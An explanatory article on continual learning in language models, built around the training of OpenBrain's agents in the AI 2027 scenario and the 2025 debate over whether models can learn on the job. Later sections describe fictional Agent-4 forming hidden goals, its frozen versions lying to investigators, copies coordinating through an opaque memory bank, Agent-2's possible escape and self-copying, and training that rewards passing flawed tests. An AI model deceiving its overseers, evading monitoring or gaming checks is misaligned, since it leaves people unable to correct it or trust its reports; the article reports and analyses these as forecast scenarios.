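# Continuous training of AI agents in AI 2027 and the debate over continual learning

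## What does it mean for a language model to keep learning?

A large language model is a neural network that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. Its developer normally trains it for weeks or months, stops, tests the result and releases it. The network itself then stays the same, however many people use it. Continual learning is the ability to keep gaining skills and knowledge from experience without losing earlier ones. Researchers were already studying the obstacles to it in the 1980s, and in 2025 several commentators named it as the main ability that AI still lacked.

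*AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean and Scott Alexander published in April 2025, is a forecast written as a story about an AI that never stops training. It follows OpenBrain, a fictional company a few months ahead of its rivals, as it builds a series of AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on a computer with little human oversight. The first is Agent-0, and from Agent-2 on OpenBrain uses continuous training, which means updating the same model every day with no planned end.

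### Weights, training and checkpoints

A neural network consists of layers of simple units joined by connections. Each connection has a numerical strength called a weight, and the weights determine how the network responds to a given input. During training, an algorithm measures how far the network's output is from what the developer wanted, adjusts each weight slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this an enormous number of times. What the network learns about commas or capital cities is spread across the weights, not written in by developers as rules.

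The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by more than 100 independent experts published in February 2026, divides model training into two main stages. In pretraining, the developer feeds the network billions or trillions of examples of text, pictures and other material. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and it produces a base model with broad knowledge but no particular way of behaving. Post-training then shapes the model's skills and conduct. In some of this work, developers show the model good examples to imitate. Much of the rest is reinforcement learning, in which the model's attempts at a task are scored and training makes high-scoring actions more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. The scores can come from people who compare answers or from an automatic check, such as whether code passes its tests.

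During training, the developer saves copies of the weights, called checkpoints. An engineer can run a checkpoint, test it, give it to users, or load it and continue training from that point. *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026) gives the example of nanoGPT, a small public program for training language models, which can load a checkpoint and resume training on new text with the same objective. No checkpoint is mathematically the last one, so a model is finished when its developer decides to stop training it.

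### Train, freeze, test, release

Most developers stop training, at least for a while. They pick a checkpoint and freeze it, so that its weights no longer change. They run pre-deployment evaluations, which test what the model can do and how it behaves. Then they connect it to a chat window, search tools and filters that block harmful content, and deploy the whole system. Deployment may be external, to customers or the public, or internal, to the company's own staff, sometimes well before any public release.

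Freezing a model keeps its test results relevant after release. *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories* (Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard picture of a released model, in which it carries no information from one interaction to the next. Individual answers vary because the model picks its words partly at random, but the same input has the same odds of producing any given answer for every user on every day. A tester who studies the checkpoint is therefore studying the same model that customers will use, and it changes only if the developer or a user deliberately changes it, for example through a new round of training.

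In practice, developers alternate between post-training and testing until the results satisfy them. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, they often keep adjusting a model after its release by training it further and giving it access to databases of recent facts. Each round of training produces a new checkpoint. The weights don't change between rounds, which is what people mean when they call today's models frozen or static.

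### Online learning and batch updates

*Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), a textbook, gives a simple example of batch learning, in which a model never learns after release. A manufacturer trains a detector on pictures of cats and dogs, builds it into a cat door that admits only cats, installs the door in a customer's house and never updates the detector.

At the other extreme is online learning, in which a model updates after every example. *Online Learning* (Hoi, Sahoo and colleagues, 2018) explains it with a spam filter. The filter labels each incoming email as spam or not, receives the right answer, computes its loss (a number for how wrong it was) and adjusts its weights before the next email arrives. Success is usually measured by regret, which is the filter's total loss minus the total loss of the best fixed filter chosen in hindsight. If regret grows more slowly than the number of emails,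 the average gap per email shrinks towards zero, and a filter that began with no knowledge ends up doing about as well as the best fixed one.

People use the term "online learning" loosely. *Learning from Data Streams* (Read and Žliobaitė, 2022) defines learning as online only if the model updates at every step, from the newest example, without storing past examples to reuse. In batch-incremental learning, a developer collects examples and updates the model on a group of them, whether every minute or once a month. In batch learning, the model changes only when someone replaces it with a newly trained one. By these definitions, the daily updates of Agent-2, which *AI 2027* describes as "effectively" online learning, are batch-incremental.

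Whether a model updates after every example or in batches matters in practice. Strict online learning needs the right answer immediately, and Read and Žliobaitė rule it out where answers are late or missing. This is normal for language models, since a person who asks for a translation does not supply the correct one. Unlike updating after every example, updating in batches also gives the developer time between receiving data and changing the weights to throw out bad data or test the new checkpoint.

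### Continual learning and catastrophic forgetting

A language model that keeps learning has to retain its existing skills, such as arithmetic, while it learns new material, such as tax law. Much of the research on data streams focuses on adapting quickly to new conditions and gives little attention to retaining what was learned under old ones. That suits a spam filter, which can forget old spam because it only has to catch this month's.

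*Continual Learning in Transition* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the classical version of the problem. Tasks arrive one after another, each with its own data and loss. When the model reaches task *k*, it trains on that task's data and has little or no access to the data for tasks 1 to *k* − 1. The aim is to keep the sum of the expected losses over all *k* tasks low, including those whose data is no longer available.

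The usual problem is catastrophic forgetting, the loss of earlier skills when a network trains on new material. McCloskey and Cohen gave the classic demonstration in 1989. They trained a small network on the seventeen single-digit sums that add one, from 1 + 1 to 9 + 1 and from 1 + 2 to 1 + 9, until it answered all of them correctly. Then they trained it on the sums that add two. After a single round of the new sums, the network could no longer answer the old ones properly. Even its answer to 2 + 1, which belongs to both sets, got worse in that round.

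The network forgets the ones because both sets of sums use the same weights. Training on the twos moves the weights to wherever the error on the twos is smallest, and nothing in the procedure pulls them back towards the values that worked for the ones. McCloskey and Cohen found catastrophic interference when a network learned things in sequence but not when it learned them together, since each update in mixed training takes account of the error on both.

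Large modern networks have the same problem. In *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025) taught a language model with 1.3 billion weights 1,000 new facts, one after another. With ordinary training of all the weights, the model's score on a separate set of general-knowledge questions fell by 89%. Their own method, which changes only a few weights for each fact, limited the drop to 11%. Hou and colleagues cite a benchmark on which training on a series of new tasks weakened models' instruction following and safety behaviour as well as their general ability. A lower test score does not prove that training has erased anything, however. Hou and colleagues also cite evidence that part of the measured damage is recoverable, because the knowledge is still in the network and the model has become worse at applying it to the task.

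Freezing a model's weights completely prevents forgetting, but it also prevents learning. Large, fast updates teach the model a lot but also overwrite much of what it learned before. Researchers call this the trade-off between stability and plasticity, and every method of continual learning has to balance the two. The trade-off also explains why continuous training and continual learning need separate names. Continuous training is something a developer does to a model, while continual learning is an ability the model may or may not have. A company could train a model without pause for years and still find that it loses an old skill for each new one.

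### Three levels of continual learning

Classical research on continual learning assumed that whatever a model learns ends up in its weights. Hou and colleagues describe how the term has since widened to cover systems that learn by other means, such as notes an agent keeps for itself or a library of reusable procedures it has written. With the wider usage, two people can easily agree on all the facts but disagree about whether AI "has" continual learning. Pacchiardi and colleagues reduce the confusion by asking whether the change takes place in the text of the current session, in a store outside the network, or in the weights.

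Suppose a publisher uses an AI assistant to edit manuscripts. The assistant writes "percent", and an editor tells it that the house style is "per cent".

The most limited form of learning is in-context learning. If an editor tells an assistant to write "per cent" instead of "percent", the correction becomes part of the context window, the text that the model reads before it produces each reply, and the assistant writes "per cent" for the rest of the session. The model's weights don't change, so the correction is lost when the session ends, and the assistant writes "percent" again in the next one. The effect can fade even within a session, because current models tend to perform worse when the context becomes very long.

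With stored memory, the assistant also writes a line to a file: "House style: per cent, two words." At the start of the next session, the surrounding software puts that line into the context window, and the assistant gets the spelling right from the first page. The model's weights stay as they were at release. The correction is stored only in the note, which the editor can open, change or delete. But the note has an effect only when the software fetches it. If the file has grown to thousands of lines and the search misses this one, the model behaves as if nobody had ever corrected it.

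When a model learns by changing its weights, the correction becomes training material. An update makes the model more likely to write "per cent" in every later session that runs on the new weights, without fetching a note. The editor also has no line of text to inspect or delete. To undo the lesson, the developer has to return to an earlier checkpoint or train the model again. If all customers share one set of weights, the model may also start writing "per cent" for a newspaper whose style is "percent".

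A single correction is also poor training material. Lin and colleagues say that when a system must learn a user's preference from one message, repeated updates on such limited and narrow data are likely to damage its general abilities. In their experiment, they trained the model on a batch of 64 paraphrases of each fact. A human copy editor would probably need to hear the rule only once. This is a difference in sample efficiency, which is how much a learner improves from each example or attempt.

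Pacchiardi and colleagues express all of this in one notation, with *z* for the internal state of the system at a given turn of a given session and *x* for the input. The system draws its reply from a probability distribution that depends on both, *p*(· | *z*, *x*). In a frozen system with no memory, *z* never changes, so only the input affects the distribution. In-context learning adds the transcript of the session to *z*, stored memory adds the notes, and learning in the weights changes the network itself. One product can do all of these at once. Notes and weights can be specific to one user or shared by all users, whereas a session normally belongs to one person.

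They describe in-context learning and memory features as already widely used, and changing the weights after deployment as a research topic. They don't count a one-off round of training started by a user, or the release of a new version, as continual learning, because in both cases somebody decided to change the system and it didn't adapt by itself to what it encountered. This distinction bears on *AI 2027*. It is clear enough for a company that releases two models a year, but much less clear for one that trains a new version every night on the previous day's work. The developer still makes each update, but users would see a system that learns on the job.

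## How are the agents in AI 2027 trained?

In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain moves to continuous training in stages. In late 2025, it still more or less finishes training a model before using it. By January 2027, it updates a model every day, and by that autumn a single process trains its newest agent in both skills and conduct. In *Compute Forecast*, co-author Dean (2025) estimates the computing power this would take, giving each agent a training period and a budget counted in individual additions and multiplications.

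| Agent | Training period | Computation | At work in the story from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-1 | July 2025 to February 2026 | 4 × 10²⁷ | late 2025 |
| Agent-2 | April 2026 to March 2027 | 2 × 10²⁸ | January 2027 |
| Agent-3 | March to August 2027 | a further 10²⁸ | March 2027 |
| Agent-4 | August to December 2027 | a further 10²⁸ | September 2027 |

Every agent starts work before its training period ends. Agent-3 is already writing OpenBrain's code in the month when its period begins.

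### Agent-1 and Agent-2

AI 2027 already calls "finishes training" "a bit of a misnomer" for Agent-1, because OpenBrain often replaces the model with a newer version trained on extra data, or retrains part of it to fix a weakness. Each update has a particular purpose. For example, if Agent-1 is much better at Python than at obscure programming languages, OpenBrain generates practice material in those languages. It also designs a course to teach the model to use Slack, the office messaging program. Real developers already keep adjusting their models after release in much the same way.

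In January 2027, OpenBrain is post-training Agent-2 on data from several sources, including synthetic data, which AI models write and OpenBrain checks for quality, and recordings that people are paid to make of themselves carrying out long tasks. AI 2027 estimates that the recordings require about 20,000 full-time workers at $100 an hour, or $4 billion a year. OpenBrain also trains Agent-2 almost continuously by reinforcement learning on a growing collection of video games, coding challenges and research tasks. Every day it updates the weights, using data that the previous day's version generated.

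OpenBrain doesn't release Agent-2 to the public, citing the danger. Its safety team finds that the model might be able to survive and copy itself if it escaped. OpenBrain also wants to use Agent-2 for its own AI research. According to a footnote, further post-training is still bringing large gains, so the company has no particular reason to stop and turn the current version into a product.

### The daily loop

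Write θₜ for Agent-2's weights on day *t*, and *p*(*y* | *x*, θₜ) for the probability that a model with those weights responds to task *x* with attempt *y*. The scenario describes the method in only a few sentences, but they imply a cycle like this one:

1. Many copies of the model, all running on θₜ, attempt tasks from the current collection.
2. An automatic test or another AI model gives each attempt a score *r*(*x*, *y*), such as 1 for code that passes its tests and 0 for code that fails.
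3. OpenBrain filters out poor or faulty material. The rest, together with any new human recordings, forms the day's training data, *D*ₜ.
4. A training algorithm *U* adjusts the weights, so that θₜ₊₁ = *U*(θₜ, *D*ₜ).
5. The copies load θₜ₊₁ and start on the next day's tasks.

For synthetic data, the authors give rejection sampling as an example of step 3. The model writes many answers, the developer throws out the bad ones, and the model trains on the rest. Reinforcement learning also makes use of bad attempts. A simple version of its update is

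θₜ₊₁ = θₜ + η × average of [(*r*(*x*, *y*) − *r̄*(*x*)) × ∇log *p*(*y* | *x*, θₜ)].

Here *r̄*(*x*) is the average score of all attempts at the task, the term with ∇ is the direction to move the weights to make attempt *y* more likely, and η sets the step size. Suppose eight copies attempt a coding task and two pass. The average score is 0.25, so each success gets a factor of +0.75 and each failure a factor of −0.25. The update makes the two working solutions more likely and the six failures less likely.

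If all eight copies pass or all eight fail, every factor is zero and the model learns nothing from the task. As the model improves, it therefore runs out of tasks it can learn from, which is a good reason for OpenBrain to keep adding harder ones.

The formula also shows how a model can learn from its own output. If Agent-2 imitated everything it wrote the day before, the changes to its weights would cancel out on average. It improves because the scores separate good attempts from bad ones, so the quality of the scoring limits how much it can improve.

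By March 2027, three huge datacentres full of Agent-2 copies are generating data day and night, and another two are updating the weights. Dean's forecast for that quarter, however, assigns 27% of OpenBrain's computing power to synthetic data and 30% to training. The difference may be one of classification, because reinforcement learning requires the model to produce attempts during training, and these could count as either synthetic data or training. Dean also calls this part of the forecast a best guess.

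Running the loop across several sites creates a security problem, because the sites have to send each other the weights. Chinese agents steal Agent-2 in February 2027. In the current web version of *AI 2027*, they start a routine update, or wait for one, and copy the checkpoint in pieces from about 25 servers. The simplest solid defence after the theft would be to close all the fast connections out of the datacentres, but OpenBrain keeps the links between its training sites open, with more monitoring and encryption, because slowing them down would hold back progress too much.

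### Iterated distillation and amplification

Agent-3 comes out of two breakthroughs in March 2027. One is a new form of internal reasoning and memory. The other is a better way to learn from expensive, high-effort solutions, called iterated distillation and amplification. Amplification means spending extra computation to get better answers than a model *M*₀ normally gives. Distillation means training a new model, *M*₁, to reach the same results faster and more cheaply. The developer then amplifies *M*₁, and so on:

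*M*₀ → Amp(*M*₀) → *M*₁ → Amp(*M*₁) → *M*₂ → …

Suppose a hotel booking program sometimes gives two guests the same room, and *M*₀ fixes bugs of this kind on the first try 20% of the time. OpenBrain amplifies *M*₀ by running ten copies separately, testing each copy's code and keeping a version that passes. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. The amplified system is much better than *M*₀, but it takes at least ten times as much computation to run.

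OpenBrain then repeats this on thousands of similar bugs and trains the model on the successful fixes. Suppose the resulting model, *M*₁, fixes 50% of them on the first try. At least one of ten copies would then succeed about 99.9% of the time (1 − 0.5¹⁰), so further amplification would add little on bugs this easy. OpenBrain moves on to harder bugs, which *M*₁ fixes only 20% of the time, and repeats the process.

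This method depends on the tests. Without them, OpenBrain would have ten proposed fixes, two of them good on average, and no way to tell which. Choosing at random would return the success rate to 20%. Bad tests could be worse than none, because training would then teach *M*₁ to write whatever passes them.

*AI 2027* notes that early versions of the method have worked for years in mathematics and coding, where answers are easy to check. Its main example is AlphaGo, a Go-playing program that used a search through possible moves for amplification, and reinforcement learning to teach the network to find strong moves with less searching. For Agent-3, *AI 2027* assumes that models have become good enough at judging subjective things, such as the quality of a piece of work, to provide the scores there too. In the story, "research taste", the judgement of what to study and which experiments to run,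 is still hard to train because feedback takes longer to arrive and there is less data.

The method fits into the daily loop. The attempts, scoring and filtering are the amplification, and the update is the distillation. With Agent-3, more effort goes into each training example. The model can think for longer, use tools or consult other AIs before OpenBrain trains it to reach the same conclusion in fewer steps.

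### Agent-3 and Agent-4

OpenBrain trains Agent-3 in a fairly conventional order. After pretraining, it trains the model to behave as a helpful, harmless and honest assistant, and then to carry out long tasks as an agent. Since Agent-3 can write code better than any human, OpenBrain uses it to produce new training tasks quickly. In one kind of task, a thousand copies of Agent-3 get a few hundred chips, an internet connection and some research problems, and they score higher the more impressive their joint progress is.

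In June 2027 OpenBrain decides to continue near-continuous reinforcement learning rather than start any new giant training runs. By then its AIs have made algorithmic research ten times faster, but its stock of chips is growing only at the normal rate, so computing power limits overall progress. The scenario doesn't explain how this leads to the decision, but the likely reason is that a giant run would occupy a large share of the chips for months while the methods behind it went out of date. Dean estimates that one large pretraining run in 2024 took about four months. At its June 2027 pace, OpenBrain would make more than three years' worth of algorithmic progress in that time.

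Dean's figures are consistent with the decision, with no large pretraining run in 2027 and 90% to 95% of that year's training computation going to post-training. But training falls from 30% of OpenBrain's computing power in the first quarter to 20% in the last, while research experiments rise from 14% to 35%. OpenBrain keeps its continuous training at a roughly constant size and uses most of its new chips to look for better methods.

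Agent-4 appears in September 2027, and *AI 2027* gives two accounts of its origin. According to an appendix, it starts as a copy of Agent-3 and then goes through a huge online training programme. According to a footnote, it has an architecture that did well in small trials, which OpenBrain then scaled up over about three weeks on a large part of its hardware. The first account fits Dean's figures and the June decision better. The difference matters because a copy would start with everything in Agent-3's weights, including its faults, whereas a network trained from scratch would inherit only what came through its training data.

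In the appendix's account, OpenBrain no longer trains conduct and skills in separate stages. Teams of Agent-4 copies, organised like companies, work on long and difficult projects, mostly in simulations. Copies of Agent-3 and Agent-4 grade them on their results and also on their behaviour, including their answers to questions about politics and moral dilemmas. Both grades then serve as a training signal. One simple way to write the combined score is

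*r*(*x*, *y*) = *r*_task(*x*, *y*) + λ *r*_conduct(*x*, *y*),

where λ sets how much conduct counts. The authors give no such formula, but they do say that only a small part of the training aims at honesty, which would correspond to a small λ.

OpenBrain could tell when Agent-3's training in good conduct had ended and its training on long tasks had begun, but any update to Agent-4 may change both its conduct and its ability to do long tasks. This is a bigger change than the frequency of the updates. Some of the graders are also copies of the model in training, so the standard OpenBrain uses to score Agent-4 can shift as Agent-4 changes. In the story, Agent-4 ends up with goals of its own, which OpenBrain's tests only partly detect.

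### Where the data comes from

Agent-2 has no customers to learn from. The public uses Agent-1 and a cheaper version of it. From July 2027, people also use Agent-3-mini, a smaller model distilled from Agent-3. AI 2027 doesn't mention data from any of these products in its description of the daily updates.

It is also unclear how much Agent-2 learns from its own job. Thousands of copies do research for OpenBrain, but AI 2027 doesn't specify whether records of that work go into the next day's training data. The sources it lists are synthetic data, recordings of humans, and set tasks for reinforcement learning. Real research is definitely part of training only for Agent-4, and it plays a minor role.

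Set tasks are practical for training because the developer can run the same task thousands of times, reset it after each attempt and score the result immediately. A real project may take weeks and happen only once, and people may still disagree about whether it went well. A model trained on set tasks can become very good at unfamiliar work of a similar kind, but that is different from learning the habits of a particular office by working there.

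AI 2027 also doesn't say how long an update to Agent-2 takes, whether anyone tests the new version before the copies load it, or how OpenBrain avoids catastrophic forgetting. Mixing old tasks with new ones would help prevent forgetting, and the expanding collection of tasks may well do that, but AI 2027 doesn't discuss it.

### The memory banks

Agent-3 and its successors have a second way to retain information. Earlier agents kept notes as text, but Agent-3's long-term memory consists of vectors, long lists of numbers that the network can read directly but people can't easily interpret. Some memory banks last for a single task, while others serve all the agents that work for a particular person or company, or that do a particular type of job.

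Stored memory is separate from the daily updates. A copy of Agent-3 could save something at noon, and another copy with access to the same memory bank could use it a minute later. OpenBrain can also erase or suspend a copy's memory, and its safety team does this to ask Agent-3 the same question twice. Erasing a memory doesn't change the skills in the weights.

In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain decides to investigate Agent-4 before going further and locks the shared memory bank. Half a million copies of Agent-4 can no longer use it to communicate quickly without words, and have to message each other in English. Each copy is as capable as before, and possibly as misaligned, but the copies can't coordinate as easily.

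Continuous training is connected to this kind of memory in one way. The same breakthrough lets the model pass vectors back to itself as it reasons, instead of only words. This slows down training on existing text, because a network that reads only words can process a whole known sentence at once, while one that depends on its own previous vectors has to go word by word. AI 2027 predicts that the trade-off will improve by April 2027, partly because post-training will make up more of the training. In reinforcement learning the model already writes its attempts word by word, so the change slows training less.

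### Would monthly releases change the story?

Each daily version of Agent-2 stays frozen for one day. If OpenBrain kept the loop running in the background but gave its researchers and research agents a new frozen version only once a month, they would be using weights about two weeks old on average.

In early 2027 this would probably make little difference. Agent-2 already triples the speed of OpenBrain's algorithmic progress in January, and a version frozen that month could still help find the breakthroughs that lead to Agent-3. The plot depends mainly on AIs doing research that leads to better AIs, and that can happen with models that never change between releases.

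The delay would matter more by September, when OpenBrain makes a year's worth of algorithmic progress every week. By the end of each month, its agents would be about four years of progress behind the newest methods. If the copies generating training data also stayed frozen for a month, there would be one round of improvement a month instead of about thirty, although each round could be much larger.

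DeepCent, the leading Chinese company in AI 2027, receives one stolen checkpoint of Agent-2 and none of OpenBrain's later updates, which allows a rough comparison between the two companies. DeepCent gets the model running and continues post-training it, and by August it is progressing at half of OpenBrain's pace. AI 2027 attributes this gap mainly to DeepCent's shortage of computing power.

Monthly public releases would change the plot much more. OpenBrain had agreed to share its models with the UK's AI Security Institute before deployment, but it counts only external releases as deployment, so in May 2027 the British government still hasn't been told about its internal models. In August the White House gives Britain and its other closest intelligence allies limited access to some copies of Agent-3. In October a whistleblower reveals Agent-4, and the allies realise that they have seen only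 glimpses of obsolete models. This secrecy doesn't depend on daily training. OpenBrain could also have hidden a series of frozen models, and it could have published a checkpoint every month while continuing to train daily.

Freezing the weights would not have given Agent-4 better goals. In the slowdown ending, researchers take frozen versions of Agent-4 from one and two weeks earlier, isolate them, and ask each the same questions about its past research. The old versions also lie, but they can't coordinate their answers, so they contradict one another. These contradictions help convince OpenBrain's leaders to shut Agent-4 down.

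## Why was continual learning called the missing capability in 2025?

Unlike Agent-2, the models people could use in 2025 had frozen weights. That June, Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster who interviews AI researchers, argued in an essay that models' inability to learn on the job was a main reason companies got so little humanlike work out of them.

Patel had spent more than a hundred hours building language model tools to help him produce the show. He used them to tidy automatic transcripts, pick clips to post online and write essays with him a passage at a time. These are short tasks with text as input and output, so they ought to suit a language model, but Patel rated the results five out of ten. He was more bothered that the score stayed at five, whereas his human editors had become extremely good.

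His argument has four premises:

1. People are useful at work mainly because they improve with practice, and less because of their raw intelligence.
2. A language model doesn't improve by working for someone.
3. Prompts, notes and summaries can't replace practice.
4. Reinforcement learning built for each task can't replace it either.

He concluded that companies could hand many tasks to models but few whole jobs. He estimated that if AI progress had stopped in June 2025, less than 25% of white-collar employment would have disappeared. He disagreed with Anthropic researchers Sholto Douglas and Trenton Bricken. Bricken had said on the podcast that AI would automate white-collar work within five years even without further progress, because data on such work is so easy to collect.

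For the same reason, Patel expected AI to become much more capable once models can learn continually. Unlike people, copies of a model could merge what they have learned. If thousands of copies each learned a different job and then merged their knowledge, one model would know every job. Patel thought that model might in effect become superintelligent without any further advance in algorithms.

### How much of a job is learning?

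Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, went through the essay point by point in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning* (2025). He thinks frozen models at the 2025 level would still have transformed the economy, because companies would have rebuilt their work around what models can do instead of waiting for a model that fits a human job. This doesn't quite contradict Patel's estimate, because Patel counts the jobs that would disappear and Mowshowitz means a broader kind of change. Mowshowitz also admits that nobody agrees on what "transformational" means.

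Mowshowitz also thinks Patel underrates the time and money it takes to train people. An American doctor needs a college degree, four years of medical school and about four years of residency, and many employees don't earn back their costs for years. Hardly any company had put that much effort into adapting a model to one role, so Patel was comparing trained people with software that had received little training for the job. Mowshowitz considers the companies' choice sensible while models are improving so quickly.

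Ryan Greenblatt, of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, agreed with Patel that mass automation of office work would need further progress. But in a reply to the essay, he argued that for most useful tasks, something other than an inability to learn on the job was holding models back. Coding agents in mid-2025 couldn't match what a person does in three hours, usually because they got confused or were bad at acting as agents. This is a good objection to the first premise, at least for software. A person has little time to learn on the job in three hours, so a model's inability to do so can't explain much of the gap.

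In his second essay, *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel rejected another explanation for the modest use of AI, that companies adopt any new technology slowly. He pointed out that companies hire people all the time, even though hiring is risky because it is hard to tell who is good. An AI that worked like a person would be easier to take on, since it could read a company's files and messages in minutes and the company could copy one that had already proved itself. Patel therefore took the low revenue of AI companies as evidence that the models lacked something.

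### Notes and the saxophone

Patel compares using a language model to teaching the saxophone through written notes, where each session is a new student and the prompt is the notes. A child normally learns the instrument by blowing into it, listening to the sound and adjusting. In Patel's version, the student gets one attempt, and at the first mistake the teacher sends her away and writes down what went wrong. The next student reads the notes, tries to play Charlie Parker without any practice and fails, and the teacher improves the notes for the one after. Patel thinks no set of notes would ever be good enough.

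Patel did see models learn within a session. When he wrote an essay with one, its suggestions were bad for about four paragraphs, then became good after he rewrote them. The model lost what it had learned when the session ended. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, carries a long session forward by summarising it, but Patel found that it would often undo an improvement he had worked hard on because the summary left out the reason for it.

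Mowshowitz has practical answers to these complaints. If a few corrected paragraphs are enough to teach a model Patel's style, Patel could put such corrections into the context window at the start of every session. This would probably help a lot with taste and style. For code, a programmer can explain the reason for an improvement in a comment beside it, where the model will read it before changing anything. Mowshowitz says he doesn't know whether that works. Writing such comments also requires somebody to notice at the time which knowledge will matter later, and much of what an experienced worker knows never gets written down.

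Mowshowitz isn't sure about the saxophone analogy either. Unlike the teacher, a model's user can send in the same student in the same state of mind as often as he likes, with a library of notes and any tools he can build. Mowshowitz says that with enough work, he could write a program that makes a robot play the saxophone almost perfectly. An employer might be satisfied with that, but the programmer would be doing much of the learning.

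Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, thinks it is a mistake to compare AI with people. In a 2025 post on his site Interconnects, he compared AI to aviation, saying the industry is no longer trying to build a bird and wants to get from the Wright brothers to the 737 as fast as possible. He calls continual learning "a systems problem rather than a learning problem". Everything he had published on the site came to about 500,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), which would have fitted in an existing model's context window, but even he had never tried giving it all to a model. Lambert expected products to handle this kind of material better in 2026, and the result to feel like rapid adaptation by 2027. Mowshowitz makes a similar point in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Richard Sutton*, noting that a whole system can learn continually even if the language model inside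 it doesn't.

Lambert's plan depends on the record containing the important knowledge. That is plausible for an editor, whose drafts and corrections are already text, but much less plausible for a saxophonist. Lambert concedes that more context may not produce what AI companies call superintelligence, and that work such as new biological research will need models trained for it.

### Reinforcement learning for every task

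A developer can change the weights, but Patel objects that somebody has to build the training. His editors improved by noticing small things and thinking about what his audience liked, and he never had to design a scored exercise for each part of their work. A smarter model might turn his general comments into practice problems for itself, but he thought this would be very hard and might not work for many kinds of task.

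Greenblatt suspects that people on the job do something much like reinforcement learning. They hear from a colleague or see for themselves that something went well or badly, and they adjust. Models are worse at judging their own work, especially when training rewards them for passing their own judgement, and they need more examples to learn from. Both differences are a matter of degree and were shrinking. For Patel's podcast tasks, Greenblatt thought simple additional training with a bit of reinforcement learning would probably be enough, and that an AI could run it. No company was offering this as an easy feature.

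Greenblatt also estimated that a human brain performs perhaps 3 × 10²³ operations in a lifetime. He expected AI companies to soon use 10²⁷ operations on a single training run, equivalent to more than 3,000 lifetimes. Agent-1's training run in Dean's forecast would be equivalent to about 13,000. If a model could learn as efficiently as the best people, with about as much computation as a brain uses, existing chips would be enough to make it vastly superhuman almost at once. Greenblatt therefore expects developers to make up for poor sample efficiency by building huge numbers of practice tasks and copying each lesson to every user. He guesses that AI research will be fully automated before any model matches the best people at learning on the job.

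*AI 2027* describes much the same route, which Patel criticized in December. AI companies were paying for practice environments that teach a model to use a web browser or build a financial model in Excel. Patel argued that this money is wasted if models will soon learn such things on the job. If they won't, he argued, then artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as AI that can automate about 95% of knowledge work, isn't close.

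Patel's example came from a dinner with a biologist and an AI researcher. The biologist's work included looking at slides to decide whether a dot was a macrophage, a kind of immune cell, or only looked like one. The AI researcher said that image classification is a textbook problem and that they could easily train a model to do it. Patel thought this missed the point, because it isn't worth building one training process for the way a particular laboratory prepares its slides and another for every other small task in the day. Human workers are valuable, in his view, because nobody has to build a training process for each task they do.

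The macrophage example is stronger than the argument about spending, which ignores timing. A company that expects models to learn on the job in three years may still earn back the cost of training them to use Excel within one year. Patel considered the reply that companies are training these skills to build an automated AI researcher, which would then solve continual learning. In 2025 he found it "super implausible" that a system without a child's ability to learn would discover an algorithm that people had been seeking for most of a century. He added that nobody needs to teach a model PowerPoint to automate research. But a company might do both, and use the income from office work to pay for the research. Patel later moved to much shorter forecasts in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026).

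### Sutton, Karpathy and Sutskever

That autumn Patel interviewed three prominent researchers who agreed that models don't learn as people do but had different ideas about what was missing.

Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, thinks language models are the wrong place to start. In April 2025 he and David Silver wrote of a coming "era of experience", and he explained the idea in Patel's interview *Richard Sutton* (September 2025). An agent acts, sees what happens and receives rewards throughout its life. Its knowledge consists of predictions about these events, which it can check against what happens next and correct. A language model instead learns what a person would say. In an ordinary conversation it gets no signal about whether its answer was right, and its weights stay the same even if the user reacts unexpectedly. Sutton also holds that the world is too big to teach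 an agent everything in advance, so it has to learn about its own clients and colleagues by dealing with them.

In a later Sequoia Capital interview, *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Sutton called the use of synthetic data "a big mistake". Javed, his former student and now his business partner, asked who would generate it if all the engineers at the AI companies went on vacation. That objection would apply to Agent-2 too, despite its daily updates. Agent-3's ability to produce training tasks partly addresses Javed's objection, but not Sutton's complaint that any simulated world is tiny compared with the real one.

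Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, disagrees with Sutton about where to begin training agents. In Patel's interview *Andrej Karpathy* (October 2025), he recalled an early OpenAI project to train agents to use web pages with a keyboard and mouse. An agent that starts by hitting keys at random rarely earns a reward, so it has almost nothing to learn from. Developers have since made progress with such agents by starting from a language model. Karpathy lists continual learning as one of several deficits, along with poor computer use and a lack of intelligence. He guesses that fixing them all will take about a decade, an intuition he says comes from some fifteen years in the field.

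Karpathy thinks language models lack something like sleep. A person builds up a kind of context window during the day, and at night the brain distils part of it into its own weights. He suggests that each user might have a small set of additional weights, trained on that user's sessions. Agent-2 is updated daily, but the updates may not include anything from the work it did that day.

Patel calculated how much more a model stores for each token in its context window than for each token in its training data. Meta trained the 70-billion-weight version of Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens, so its weights can store roughly 0.07 bits per token. While the model reads a prompt, it keeps about 320 kilobytes of intermediate results per token, around 35 million times as much. Karpathy compares the weights to a hazy recollection of something you read a year ago, and the context window to working memory.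 The figures measure storage and not understanding, but they fit Patel's experience that a model is at its best in the middle of a session.

Karpathy is more critical of reinforcement learning than Patel is. If a model makes a hundred attempts at a mathematics problem and three reach the right answer, training makes every step in those three attempts more likely, including any wrong turns. A person would instead go back over the solution and work out which parts were good. The simple formula for Agent-2's update also reinforces any wrong turns in successful attempts.

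Sutton's remedy is a value function, which estimates how well things are going at each moment. When a chess program captures a piece, its estimate of its prospects rises, and that rise can reinforce the capture long before the game ends. Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, also expects value functions to help. But he thinks they only make learning faster, and that the deeper problem is that models generalise much worse than people do.

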